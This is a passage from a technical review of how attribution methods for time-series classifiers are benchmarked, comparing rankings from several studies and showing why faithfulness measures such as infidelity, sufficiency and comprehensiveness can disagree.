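| Attribution method | Inception | ResNet | LSTM | Multilayer network | Vision transformer |
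|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Input × gradient | 3.4 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 4.0 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 8.1 |
| Saliency | 5.1 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| LIME | 6.7 | 7.8 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| KernelSHAP | 8.0 | 7.8 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Random scores | 9.9 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 |

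Feature ablation ranks best on every architecture except the multilayer network, where DeepLIFT does best. DeepLIFT is also one of the best choices for a ResNet, but one of the worst for the vision transformer. Its average rank over all five architectures doesn't show this variation, since it is 4.0, close to saliency's 3.9. Šimić and colleagues don't explain why DeepLIFT does poorly on the transformer. DeepLIFT needs a rule for passing scores back through every operation in a network. Transformers multiply activations by one another, and a version of DeepLIFT written for simpler layers may handle that operation badly.

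When Šimić and colleagues include GradCAM and Guided GradCAM, which run only on CNNs, GradCAM has an average rank of 1.7 on the ResNets, almost the same as feature ablation at 1.6. Guided GradCAM has an average rank of 5.9.

Pooling the datasets can hide differences just as large. These ranks are averages over the five architectures and two region sizes:

| Attribution method | FordA | FordB | ECG1 | ECG2 | Wafer |
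|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Input × gradient | 2.7 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| DeepLIFT | 3.5 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Saliency | 5.1 | 6.2 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| KernelSHAP | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| LIME | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 5.8 |

Input × gradient is far ahead of saliency on the engine recordings but far behind it on the heart recordings. Over all five datasets, input × gradient is slightly better, at 3.6 against 3.9 (lower is better). Without FordB, one of the engine datasets, saliency would be ahead, at 3.4 against 3.9. The overall order of these two methods therefore depends on how many engine datasets the collection includes.

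Even feature ablation, the leading method, isn't a safe default. It lost its lead when Šimić and colleagues tested the same methods, except the two GradCAM variants and the random control, in a worked example with accelerometer recordings of epileptic seizures. Input × gradient came first and DeepLIFT was consistently second. Šimić and colleagues advise practitioners to compare as many methods as possible on their own model, and warn against declaring a method superior because it did well on one combination of dataset and model.

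### Significance tests and duplicate datasets

One attribution method may lead another in average rank by chance, so Šimić and colleagues compare methods in pairs with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test takes the difference between two methods in each setting, ranks these differences by size, and adds up the ranks separately for the settings where each method did better. If the methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the two sums should be similar.

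The smallest possible *p*-value depends on the number of settings. With five datasets, even a method that wins on all five has a *p*-value of 2/32, or 0.0625, so no difference can reach the usual 5% level. Combining five datasets with five architectures and two region sizes gives 50 settings, enough for very small *p*-values. But the test assumes that the settings are independent, and the ten results from FordA all depend on the same engine recordings.

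The datasets aren't independent either. FordA and FordB are closely related, as are ECG1 and ECG2. Across the ten methods, the average rank differs by 0.33 between FordA and FordB and by 0.18 between ECG1 and ECG2, compared with 0.98 between FordA and ECG1. The second member of each pair mostly repeats the result of the first, so the study has evidence from about three kinds of data.

Testing many pairs of methods also produces false positives. Ten methods make 45 pairs, and at the 5% level about two would appear to differ even if all ten methods were equally good. Šimić and colleagues use the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/45, the next below 0.05/44, and so on until one fails. To pass the first threshold, a method would have to beat its rival on at least 11 independent datasets without a loss.

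A cautious analysis would average the results within each dataset, treat closely related datasets as one, and then run the significance test across many unrelated datasets. Even then, a significant difference shows only that one method consistently scores higher. If feature ablation benefits from sharing a zero baseline with the deletion test, it will benefit on every dataset, and adding datasets will make its advantage look more certain.

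### A committee of classifiers

*Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* (Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2024) presents AMEE, a framework meant to recommend the best explanation for a dataset. AMEE averages over classifiers as well as replacement methods.

1. Split the data into training and test series, and train several different classifiers, called referees.
2. Take one set of attributions for the test series and replace the top 10% of time steps, then 20%, and so on up to 100%.
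3. Measure each referee's accuracy at every stage and compute the area under the accuracy curve. A smaller area means that accuracy fell sooner.
4. Repeat this with four replacement methods: the average value at that time step across the dataset, the average over all time steps, and Gaussian noise matched to each of the two.
5. For every pairing of referee and replacement method, rescale the areas so that the best explanation gets 0 and the worst gets 1.
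6. Average the rescaled areas over all the pairings, rescale the averages in the same way, and subtract them from 1. The result is the *explanation power*.

With accuracies $\mathrm{acc}_0, \dots, \mathrm{acc}_q$ and a share $\Delta k$ of the series replaced at each stage, the area in step 3 is

$$\mathrm{EAUC} = \frac{\Delta k}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\left(\mathrm{acc}_{i-1}+\mathrm{acc}_i\right).$$

The rescaling gives every pairing equal weight, but it makes the final scores depend on which explanations are compared. If one referee gives three explanations areas of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.60, their rescaled powers are 1, 0.8 and 0. Adding a terrible explanation with an area of 0.90 raises the second from 0.8 to 0.95 and the third from 0 to 0.75. An explanation power of 0.75 is therefore a poor measure of how much accuracy fell.

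Nguyen and colleagues considered five classifiers as referees: ROCKET, MrSEQL, WEASEL 2.0, a ResNet and a nearest-neighbour classifier. ROCKET feeds the output of thousands of random filters into a linear model, while MrSEQL and WEASEL 2.0 turn a series into words and look for informative ones. They included a candidate in the committee if its accuracy was at least the candidates' average or 90%, whichever was lower. The explanations included LIME and SHAP applied to ROCKET and MrSEQL, gradient-based attributions, and the weights of two simpler models.

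The first tests of AMEE used ten synthetic datasets, each with 50 time steps and a pattern covering 10% or 30% of the series. The random control came last on all ten. The ground-truth mask, scored as if it were an explanation, came first on nine. On the hardest dataset, the mask ranked sixth when the test used a single replacement method based on individual time steps, and first when it used all four methods. An earlier version of the framework added only weak noise by default, and on four of the ten datasets accuracy never changed and every explanation scored zero.

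Nguyen and colleagues also report high agreement between explanation power and F1, which combines precision and recall against the mask. This holds for the easier datasets, but on one of the two hardest, where the background is pure Gaussian noise and the pattern covers 30% of the series, the rank correlation across the eight real explanations comes to only 0.36. F1 is also a doubtful standard because they counted a step as important only if its rescaled score exceeded 0.5, so a map with one tall peak can have poor recall even if its ranking of the steps is excellent.

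SHAP applied to ROCKET ranked first on seven of 15 real datasets, and SHAP applied to MrSEQL ranked first on four. Their explanation power averaged 0.84 and 0.73, respectively, compared with 0.56 for Integrated Gradients and 0.37 for random scores. On 12 of the datasets, at least one explanation method did worse than random scores.

Results on the synthetic datasets didn't predict results on the real ones. On eight of the ten synthetic datasets, the best actual explanation was the weight vector of a ridge classifier, a linear model that ignores the order of the time steps. On the real datasets, it averaged 0.39, barely above random.

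### What a referee measures

The committee is most useful when one referee produces a wrong ranking. On a dataset of jumps recorded with an accelerometer, random scores ranked as the best explanation when the referee was a ResNet with 92% accuracy. Adding the other referees corrected this, and the three explanations that then ranked highest highlighted the parts of the jump that experts consider important. Random scores may have ranked first with the ResNet because random deletions scatter artificial values over the whole series, which can disrupt a network more than replacing one coherent stretch. AMEE can't detect this effect the way DS or CMI would, because it has no run that starts with the least relevant steps.

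But a committee doesn't test whether an explanation is faithful to the classifier it came from. The engine classifier, for example, relies on a click made by the recording equipment. If the referees have learned to recognise the fault itself, deleting the click won't affect their accuracy, so an attribution that faithfully marks the click will score worse than an unfaithful one that happens to mark the fault.

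Nguyen and colleagues aim to find an informative explanation for a dataset, and AMEE suits that goal. It ranks combinations of a classifier and an attribution method, not attribution methods alone. On PowerCons, a set of electricity measurements, SHAP has an explanation power of 1.00 with ROCKET and 0.45 with MrSEQL. On Strawberry, a set of food spectra, it has 0.40 with ROCKET and 1.00 with MrSEQL. ROCKET and MrSEQL were also candidate referees, so their explanations may have had an advantage over those of models outside the committee.

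Someone choosing an explanation for a classifier already in use should score the candidates with that classifier alone, or with several copies of it trained from different initializations. A varied set of classifiers would teach more about the data itself, such as which part of a coffee spectrum distinguishes arabica from robusta.

### Data with several channels

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification*, Serramazza, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) applied AMEE to series with several channels by joining the channels end to end. They used three-channel accelerometer data from the jumps and eight body positions tracked in videos of people doing the military press, which involves lifting a bar overhead. They compared SHAP with dCAM, a relative of GradCAM designed to separate channels.

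| Explanation | Jumps | Military press |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP on ROCKET, channels joined | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random scores | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| dCAM | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| SHAP on ROCKET, one model per channel | 0.05 | not tested |
| Ridge classifier weights | 0.00 | 0.00 |

SHAP ranks first on both datasets, but on the jumps it hardly differs from random scores, which a table of ranks alone would not show. Serramazza and colleagues suggest that the long quiet stretch after each jump may explain the small difference.

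For the military press, SHAP gave the hips the lowest importance, in line with expert opinion, while dCAM gave them the highest. dCAM could still be faithful, because it explained a different network, with 79% accuracy, which may have relied on the hips. SHAP took 24 hours on this dataset, compared with 15 minutes for dCAM.

The same study tested three datasets from the 2020 synthetic benchmark by Ismail and colleagues. The ridge classifier reached 100% accuracy on all three, while ROCKET reached 93% and 87% on the two harder ones. Because the classes differ by a constant added to or subtracted from fixed positions, a model can solve the task without using the order of the time points. Serramazza and colleagues recommend against using these datasets to evaluate time-series explanations. AMEE's synthetic tests used single channels from the same generator, which helps explain why ridge weights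 did so well in them.

In *Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series*, Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024) examined the framework of Turbé and colleagues and found that its ranking failed on some datasets and that it took a long time to run. To address this, they divided each channel into 5, 10, 15 or 20 equal chunks and computed one attribution per chunk. A military press recording has 1,288 values across eight channels, so using ten chunks per channel leaves 80 scores to estimate. Chunking made the methods faster and improved their results, but chunks that spanned all the channels worked poorly.

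SHAP and feature ablation did better than gradient-based methods across the datasets and classifiers tested. The best-ranked methods were then used to choose which channels to keep, and classifiers trained on only those channels were reportedly more accurate. This is a practical test of usefulness that needs no replacement values, but it can only confirm that a method finds good channels, not that it finds the right time steps within them.

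Segmentation may also explain why the rankings seem to disagree about SHAP. SHAP ranks first in AMEE, while KernelSHAP is near the bottom in the study by Šimić and colleagues and close to random in that of Turbé and colleagues. AMEE used SHAP from a library that divides each series into segments. Without segments, KernelSHAP has to estimate 500 coefficients for a FordA series, too many to determine from a modest number of altered copies. Its poor results may therefore reflect the settings rather than a weakness of Shapley values.

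### Consistency from one series to the next

An average over many series can hide failures on some of them, which PES is meant to capture by counting. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo, 2024) instead examines the whole distribution of score drops. In one example, replacing the top 15% of time steps lowered the predicted class's score by 66% on average, but the drop was large for two of the series shown and almost zero for two others.

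They describe the distribution with two standard statistics. If $\kappa_i$ is the average of the *i*th power of each series' deviation from the mean drop, then

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{\kappa_3}{\kappa_2^{3/2}}, \qquad \text{excess kurtosis} = \frac{\kappa_4}{\kappa_2^{2}} - 3 .$$

Skewness is negative when most series have large drops and a few have much smaller ones. Kurtosis is high when the distribution has a sharp peak and long tails. Wei and colleagues compute both at ten levels of deletion, rescale them and take the areas under the resulting curves. They call a method robust if its skewness is very negative and its kurtosis very high.

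Skewness and excess kurtosis don't depend on the size of the drops. If a method lowers the score by 90% on nine series and by 10% on the tenth, the skewness is -2.7 and the excess kurtosis is 5.1. A method that lowers the score by only 20% on nine series and by 10% on the tenth has exactly the same skewness and kurtosis. If a method lowers the score by 90% on every series, the drops have no spread, so neither statistic is defined.

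On synthetic data, KernelSHAP had the lowest average drop of six methods but the highest kurtosis for the CNN and the BiLSTM, because nearly all its drops clustered around zero. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend checking the average drop first and dismissing methods that do poorly on it. They also provide plots of the full distributions, which are easier to interpret than either statistic. Reporting the share of series whose score drops by at least half would be even simpler.

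The study covers 20 public datasets, far more than most. DeepLIFT SHAP did best for the CNNs, and Shapley Value Sampling did best for the BiLSTMs and transformers. KernelSHAP had the lowest average on all 20 datasets with all three architectures. The range of data makes these results more convincing than a ranking from five datasets. However, every test used the same Gaussian noise and noisy training as the earlier work by Turbé and colleagues, so the additional datasets can't reveal any bias that the replacement method introduces in all of them.

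### GradCAM at both ends of the table

Rankings conflict most sharply over GradCAM. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise*, compared 12 attribution methods on electrocardiograms from a hospital in Utrecht. They reduced each of 873,710 recordings to one average heartbeat. To detect each of nine diagnoses, such as atrial fibrillation, they trained ten separate ResNet-style networks from different random starting points, for a total of 90. The test set contained 1,351 recordings from 250 patients.

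For the deletion test, they replaced the 1% of data points that had the largest absolute attributions, and repeated this until they had replaced 30%. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the network scores a random patient with the diagnosis above a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and the intact networks averaged above 0.95 for every diagnosis.

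| Attribution method used for deletion | AUROC after replacing 30% |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | about 0.50 |
| Saliency, input × gradient, DeepLIFT SHAP | about 0.65 |
| Most other methods | about 0.75 |
| GradCAM | 0.92 |

Deleting the points that GradCAM ranked highest barely affected the networks, so Arends and colleagues conclude that its heatmaps are weakly connected to what the networks use. The twelve methods don't include a random control, so it isn't clear whether GradCAM did better or worse than chance. Yet on the ResNets of Šimić and colleagues, GradCAM almost tied for first place, while saliency had an average rank of only 5.9 out of 12. The type of data can't be the whole explanation, because GradCAM also did well on the fetal heart recordings, with an average rank of 1.5, and the two protocols differ in many other ways.

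| | Šimić and colleagues | Arends and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One channel | Eight leads of an electrocardiogram |
| Replaced at each step | A region of 2.5% or 10% of the series | Individual points, 1% of the data in total |
| New values | 23 replacement methods, weighted by CMI_max | Interpolation from neighbouring points plus noise |
| Deletion order | Most relevant first and least relevant first | Most relevant first only |
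| Measurement | Predicted class's probability, early steps weighted most | AUROC over the test set |

The replacement values probably affect the ranking a great deal. In a smooth heartbeat, interpolation almost restores an isolated point, so the main change is the added noise. For a linear classifier with weights $w_i$, adding noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to point $i$ typically changes the output by $|w_i|\sigma$. Saliency, which ranks points by the size of their gradients, then gives the best possible order. Replacing a point with zero instead changes the output by $w_i x_i$, which is what input × gradient and feature ablation compute. Real networks aren't linear, but a test based on noise should still favour methods that find sensitive points, such as SmoothGrad and saliency, which did well here.

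Šimić and colleagues averaged attributions over whole regions, which favours smooth heatmaps such as GradCAM's. Arends and colleagues selected individual points, which put GradCAM at a disadvantage. The points ranked highest by gradient methods could be the most sensitive ones from anywhere in the recording, whereas those ranked highest by GradCAM tend to form long runs of neighbouring points, which interpolation then replaces with a fairly smooth line.

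In a network with one-dimensional filters, GradCAM also produces a single heatmap over time, so it can't mark a moment in one lead without marking it in the other seven. The other methods can concentrate their 30% on the leads that matter. The hospital networks also repeatedly halve the time resolution. Arends and colleagues describe 22 layers with a halving after every two, which, taken literally, would shrink one heartbeat to a single position and make GradCAM's heatmap flat. Their description may be loose, but even a few halvings make the map much coarser. The ResNet design that Šimić and colleagues adapted normally keeps the full time resolution.

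Using only one deletion order makes SmoothGrad's win harder to interpret. If noise at scattered points disrupts the networks wherever it falls, deleting the least relevant points first would also disrupt them, and SmoothGrad's lead would shrink. Baer and colleagues used both orders on FordB with InceptionTime and found SmoothGrad slightly worse than random. Arends and colleagues also randomised the weights of one network layer by layer. Even with every layer randomised, the heatmaps from saliency, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation (a filtered version of saliency) still somewhat resembled the originals, so those heatmaps partly reflect something other than what the network learned.

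Rerunning the 90 networks would show which of these differences matters, if the new runs used regions of 2.5%, both deletion orders and a second replacement method such as zero. Until someone does this, GradCAM's rank in either table is a poor guide to how well it explains a classifier with several channels.

### Comparisons in papers on new methods

Papers that introduce new attribution methods also rank methods, usually with the new one first. These rankings are hard to combine because each paper uses its own evaluation. *CoLaX* uses masks and removal tests, *TimeSliver* uses retraining, and *TIMING* uses a running total of changes in the prediction.

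The choice of comparison methods matters as much as the choice of test. KernelSHAP with one coefficient per time step often does little better than random scores, so beating it is weak evidence for a new method. A claim of improvement for CNNs would require comparisons with feature ablation, GradCAM and a segmented version of SHAP, all tuned as carefully as the new method, with results published for each dataset alongside the average.

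## When faithfulness measures disagree

Many conflicts between rankings come from differences in data, classifiers and replacement values. But two measures can also rank the same two explanations in opposite orders when all three are the same. Both rankings can be correct, because the measures test different claims about the model.

### Three ways to read a heatmap

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat attributions as a forecast of how the output responds to changes in the input. The experimenter draws a perturbation $I$ from some chosen distribution and subtracts it from the series. *Infidelity* is the average squared error of the forecast:

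$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb E_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi-[\,f(x)-f(x-I)\,]\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of attributions, $I^{\top}\phi$ is the change they predict and the square brackets contain the actual change. A lower value is better.

The choice of perturbations can change which attribution method scores better on infidelity. On the toy classifier with two redundant pulses, Integrated Gradients gives each pulse 0.5 and occlusion gives each one 0. If the perturbations remove one pulse at a time, the output never changes, so occlusion has an infidelity of 0 and Integrated Gradients has 0.25. If they remove both pulses together, the output falls by 1, so Integrated Gradients has an infidelity of 0 and occlusion has 1.

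Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that the explanation with the lowest infidelity depends on how the input is perturbed. It is the gradient when single values change by tiny amounts, occlusion when single values are set to zero, and the Shapley value when the perturbed groups of values are drawn from a certain distribution. The last two results hold after rescaling by the input. They present this as a way to design new explanations, but in a benchmark it also lets the experimenter favour a method by choosing the perturbations it was built for.

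The other two measures come from a benchmark for text classifiers, which DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled from seven datasets. Both judge a selected part $R$ of the input, such as the 10% of time steps with the highest attributions:

$$\mathrm{SUFF}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{R}),\qquad \mathrm{COMP}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

Here $s$ is the probability of the originally predicted class, $x^{R}$ keeps only the selected part $R$, and $x^{\setminus R}$ keeps everything else. *Sufficiency* tests whether $R$ is enough for the prediction, so a small loss is good. *Comprehensiveness* tests whether the prediction depends on $R$, so a large loss is good. Both tests need values to replace the removed parts of the time series.

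Comprehensiveness is the drop in a most-relevant-first (MoRF) curve after the top-ranked time points, $R$, are deleted, and sufficiency is the drop in a least-relevant-first (LeRF) curve when only $R$ is left. Šimić and colleagues stop both runs after deleting half the points, so their LeRF curve shows whether the top-ranked half of a series is enough for the prediction, but not whether the top 10% is.

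### Opposite verdicts on one prediction

Suppose a series contains three patterns of equal length, A, B and C, and the classifier gives these scores when some of them are missing:

| Patterns present | Score |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.9 |
| B and C | 0.8 |
| A and C | 0.6 |
| A alone | 0.6 |
| B alone | 0.2 |

Suppose a time series contains three patterns, A, B and C, and one attribution method ranks A as the most important while another ranks B first. Keeping only A lowers the classifier's score by 0.3 and keeping only B lowers it by 0.7, so the first method does better on sufficiency. Removing A lowers the score by 0.1 and removing B lowers it by 0.3, so the second method does better on comprehensiveness. The measures disagree because A is much stronger evidence than B by itself, but the classifier can almost replace A with B and C together, and it can't replace B as well with A and C.

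The degradation score uses both the LeRF and MoRF curves, but here the result depends on how many patterns the test deletes. Suppose one method ranks the patterns A, C, B and the other B, C, A. After one deletion, the gap between the curves is -0.2 for the first method and 0.2 for the second, so the second scores higher if the test stops there. After two deletions, the gaps are 0.4 and -0.4. Averaged over both deletions, they are 0.1 and -0.1, so the first method scores higher.

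Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call two measures *rank-non-equivalent* if they can strictly rank two explanations of the same prediction in opposite orders. Using a single four-feature model and three candidate explanations, they prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are pairwise rank-non-equivalent. The figures below use their scores divided by 20, which turns them into probabilities without changing the rankings. The perturbations for infidelity remove one feature at a time, and the other two measures use the two features with the highest attributions.

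| Attributions for features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 2 and 3 | 0.064 | **0.65** | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | **0.95** |

Each measure ranks a different explanation first. The explanation in the top row exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but keeping only its two top-ranked features preserves almost none of the score. This happens because features 3 and 4 are redundant. Removing feature 3 lowers the score by only 0.10 and removing feature 4 by only 0.05, but removing both lowers it by 0.95, which perturbing one feature at a time can't reveal. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the disagreement isn't due to erratic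 model behaviour. The proof shows that such reversals can happen but doesn't establish how often they do.

### The choices inside a measure

Shanklin and colleagues break each measure into three components: the altered inputs that it compares with the original, the rule for assessing the model's response to each one, and the way it combines the assessments. They rewrite eight existing measures in this form, including these five:

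| Measure | Altered inputs | Assessment | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random perturbations | Squared error of the predicted change | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features replaced | Actual fall, paired with the group's total attribution | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | $R$ removed | Fall in the score | Single comparison |
| Area over the MoRF curve | More and more top features removed | Fall in the score | Mean |
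| Sufficiency | Only $R$ kept | Score retained | Single comparison |

The table helps explain why two measures differ. Comprehensiveness and the area over the MoRF curve score each response in the same way and differ only in how much of the input they remove. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation both compare predicted with actual changes in the model's output, but only infidelity is affected by doubling every attribution.

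Shanklin and colleagues argue that these measures don't all estimate the same quantity, so researchers can't resolve a conflict just by finding the most accurate one. The three-pattern example supports them, since its scores contain no error. In their view, the general requirement of faithfulness is incomplete. An explanation should describe the model accurately, but a heatmap doesn't specify whether its bright region is enough for the prediction, necessary for it, or a guide to the effect of small changes. Which of these matters depends on how the explanation will be used, so whoever picks a measure should justify it by that use.

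They also argue that the eight measures share one standard of accuracy, the model's response to altered inputs. This is less informative than it sounds, because their framework admits only measures that use the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. It excludes ROAR, for example, which retrains the model.

A US lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values, which divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among the input features. In their case study, Shanklin and colleagues find good grounds for a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice should show where the application fell short.

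They find no such agreement about factors that interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value gives the two interacting factors 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one separately doesn't work in general, because two factors both score zero when either alone is enough to trigger a penalty. Even in a setting with detailed rules and a stated purpose, the use settled only one of the two choices.

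### Redundant patterns and a test of necessity

Redundancy is common in time series because one event often affects several parts of the signal. In an electrocardiogram, a heart attack can raise one segment of the beat in some leads and lower it in the opposite leads. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Beyond Sufficiency* to argue that many recent attribution methods for time series look only for evidence that is sufficient for the prediction. Such a method may highlight the lowered segment even if the classifier relies mainly on the raised one.

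In their example, keeping only the raised or only the lowered segment preserves the heart attack diagnosis, but masking the raised segment reverses it, even though the lowered one remains. This is possible only if something else in the recording counts against a heart attack. Keeping only the lowered segment removes that evidence, whereas masking the raised segment leaves it in place. A sufficiency test can therefore give a good result partly because it deletes evidence against the prediction.

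Ma and colleagues add a test of necessity, which they define as the probability that removing the selected values changes the predicted class, given that keeping only those values preserves it. Their attribution method, TimePNS, first learns a small mask that preserves the prediction. It also learns a model of hidden factors that generate the series and influence one another over time. It then alters one hidden factor at a time, computes the effect on later factors, converts the result back into a series and records how far the predicted probability falls. The final explanation gives less weight to factors that cause little or no fall.

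One series from the Epilepsy dataset shows why sufficiency should not be the only test. Ma and colleagues selected the top half of the time steps with TimePNS and with two older methods, TimeX and TimeX++. All three selections scored well on sufficiency. Removing the selected steps lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.740 for TimePNS and 0.514 for TimeX++, but by only 0.001 for TimeX, so the half that TimeX left out was also enough for the prediction.

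Ma and colleagues also compared the time steps that only one method had selected. Removing those chosen only by TimePNS usually changed the prediction more than removing those chosen only by TimeX or TimeX++, with TimePNS ahead in five of six comparisons by their count of confident samples. This is partly expected, because they trained TimePNS to find necessary evidence and the test measures necessity. Its results on synthetic data with ground-truth masks are more independent. On one such dataset, SeqComb-MV, TimePNS had the highest precision of seven methods (0.92), but its recall (0.32) was lower than that of four others, as expected of a method that discards redundant evidence.

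Redundancy is also a problem for necessity tests, since neither pulse in the toy classifier is necessary by itself. TimePNS alters one hidden factor at a time, so it could discard both pulses unless its model of the series links them. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that repeating these alterations is slow.

### How often measures disagree in practice

In an early study of image classifiers, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested four attribution methods on a CNN that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They also tested an edge detector, which ignores the network, as a control. In the MoRF test, either input × gradient or SHAP did best, depending on the values used to replace pixels. In the LeRF test, the edge detector was among the top two and input × gradient came last.

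They traced the reversal to two causes. An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of plain colour, and replacing those areas with the mean removes little information. Input × gradient and SHAP also give negative scores to evidence against the predicted class. The LeRF test deletes this evidence first, which should raise the predicted probability, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so it had little room to rise. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of 80% or less, both methods did better than chance.

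Tomsett and colleagues then tested whether a measure ranks the methods in the same order on every image. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often consider rankings unreliable when alpha is below 0.65, and the highest value in the study was 0.48. Leaving out the edge detector, which had an unusually consistent rank, lowered the maximum to 0.37. The study covers one network and one dataset, and they present it as an illustration of what can go wrong, not as a general estimate.

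In DeYoung and colleagues' text benchmark, comprehensiveness and sufficiency usually ranked the same method first but ordered close rivals differently. On six of the seven datasets, LIME beat both gradients and attention weights (which a network uses to combine the words of a text) on both measures. On five datasets, gradients scored better than attention on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. However, the sufficiency scores on those five differed by only 0.009 to 0.015, and on one of them random scores did exactly as well as attention.

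In *Time to Focus*, Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) compared twelve attribution methods on six time-series datasets, with 100 test series from each. Besides infidelity, they measured sufficiency and *sensitivity*. To test sufficiency, they started from all zeros, restored the highest-ranked points first, and measured how much of a series they had to restore before 90% of the predictions matched the originals. Sensitivity is how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. The table shows six of the methods on FordA, and lower is better on all three measures. Dynamask learns a mask that marks each value as important or not.

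| Attribution method | Infidelity | Data needed for 90% agreement | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.354 | 70% | 0.091 |
| Saliency | 1.364 | 88% | 0.076 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.373 | 69% | 1.037 |
| Occlusion | 1.375 | 43% | 0.025 |
| Dynamask | 1.381 | 50% | 0.000 |
| Feature ablation | 1.387 | 44% | 0.046 |

Saliency has the second-lowest infidelity of the twelve methods but needs twice as much data as occlusion. Mercier and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods are better on infidelity, that methods that alter the input are better on sensitivity and restoration, and that no method is best overall.

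The infidelity result is weak because the worst of the twelve methods on FordA is only 3.4% above the best, and the study has no control such as a map of zeros. If a blank map also had an infidelity of about 1.38, none of these methods would usefully predict the output changes. The table also mixes scores that are already multiplied by the input, such as those from Integrated Gradients, with scores that aren't, such as those from saliency. Yeh and colleagues advise comparing the two kinds separately. The zeros in the restoration test may favour occlusion and feature ablation.

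*Don't Get Me Wrong* (Löffler, Lai and colleagues, 2022) scored nine attribution methods on six measures. One was faithfulness. The others tested whether explanations change when the network's weights are randomised, differ between classes, stay stable under small changes to the input, agree across series of the same class, and fall on labelled segments. The scores were almost uncorrelated, and no method did well on all six measures. Because the measures address different questions, these results alone aren't evidence that they conflict.

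Comparing Löffler and colleagues' two versions of the faithfulness test is more informative, because both measure the same property. One replaces individual time steps in order of importance, and the other replaces a continuous stretch around the most important step. GradCAM and Guided GradCAM did best when the test replaced individual steps but scored comparatively low when it replaced a stretch. In the Utrecht ECG study, however, GradCAM did worst when the test replaced individual points, so the choice between points and stretches can't alone explain its rank. Löffler and colleagues also scored random maps for one network on FordB, and these did fairly well on faithfulness. They also passed the weight-randomisation test, because one random map never resembles another.

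Stability can be just as misleading, because a stable explanation need not be faithful. Yeh and colleagues note that an explanation that never changes has a perfect sensitivity score of zero but contains no information. In the comparison by Mercier and colleagues, Dynamask had a sensitivity of zero on all six datasets, but on a set of brain recordings it needed 100% of the data to restore 90% of the predictions. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) describes an attack that changes a classifier's prediction while keeping its explanation close to a chosen reference.

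### Several measures or one

Tomsett and colleagues advise developers of attribution methods to report several measures. This exposes results that depend on a single test, and the evidence for a method is stronger when it scores best on every measure, as LIME nearly did on text. But measures that share a flaw, such as unsuitable replacement values, can also agree because of that flaw.

The most obvious drawback of reporting several measures is the computation required. On one pairing of network and dataset, the robustness measure that Löffler and colleagues used hit its time limit of 12 days. Users also have to choose between methods that score best on different measures, and the inventor of a method can emphasise whichever result looks best.

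Combining the measures into an index, as CMI does with size and consistency, builds a decision about how much each measure counts into the formula. In the three-pattern example, subtracting the sufficiency loss from the comprehensiveness drop gives -0.2 for A and -0.4 for B, so A ranks higher. B ranks higher if comprehensiveness counts more than twice as much as sufficiency, and nothing in the classifier's behaviour determines the right weight.

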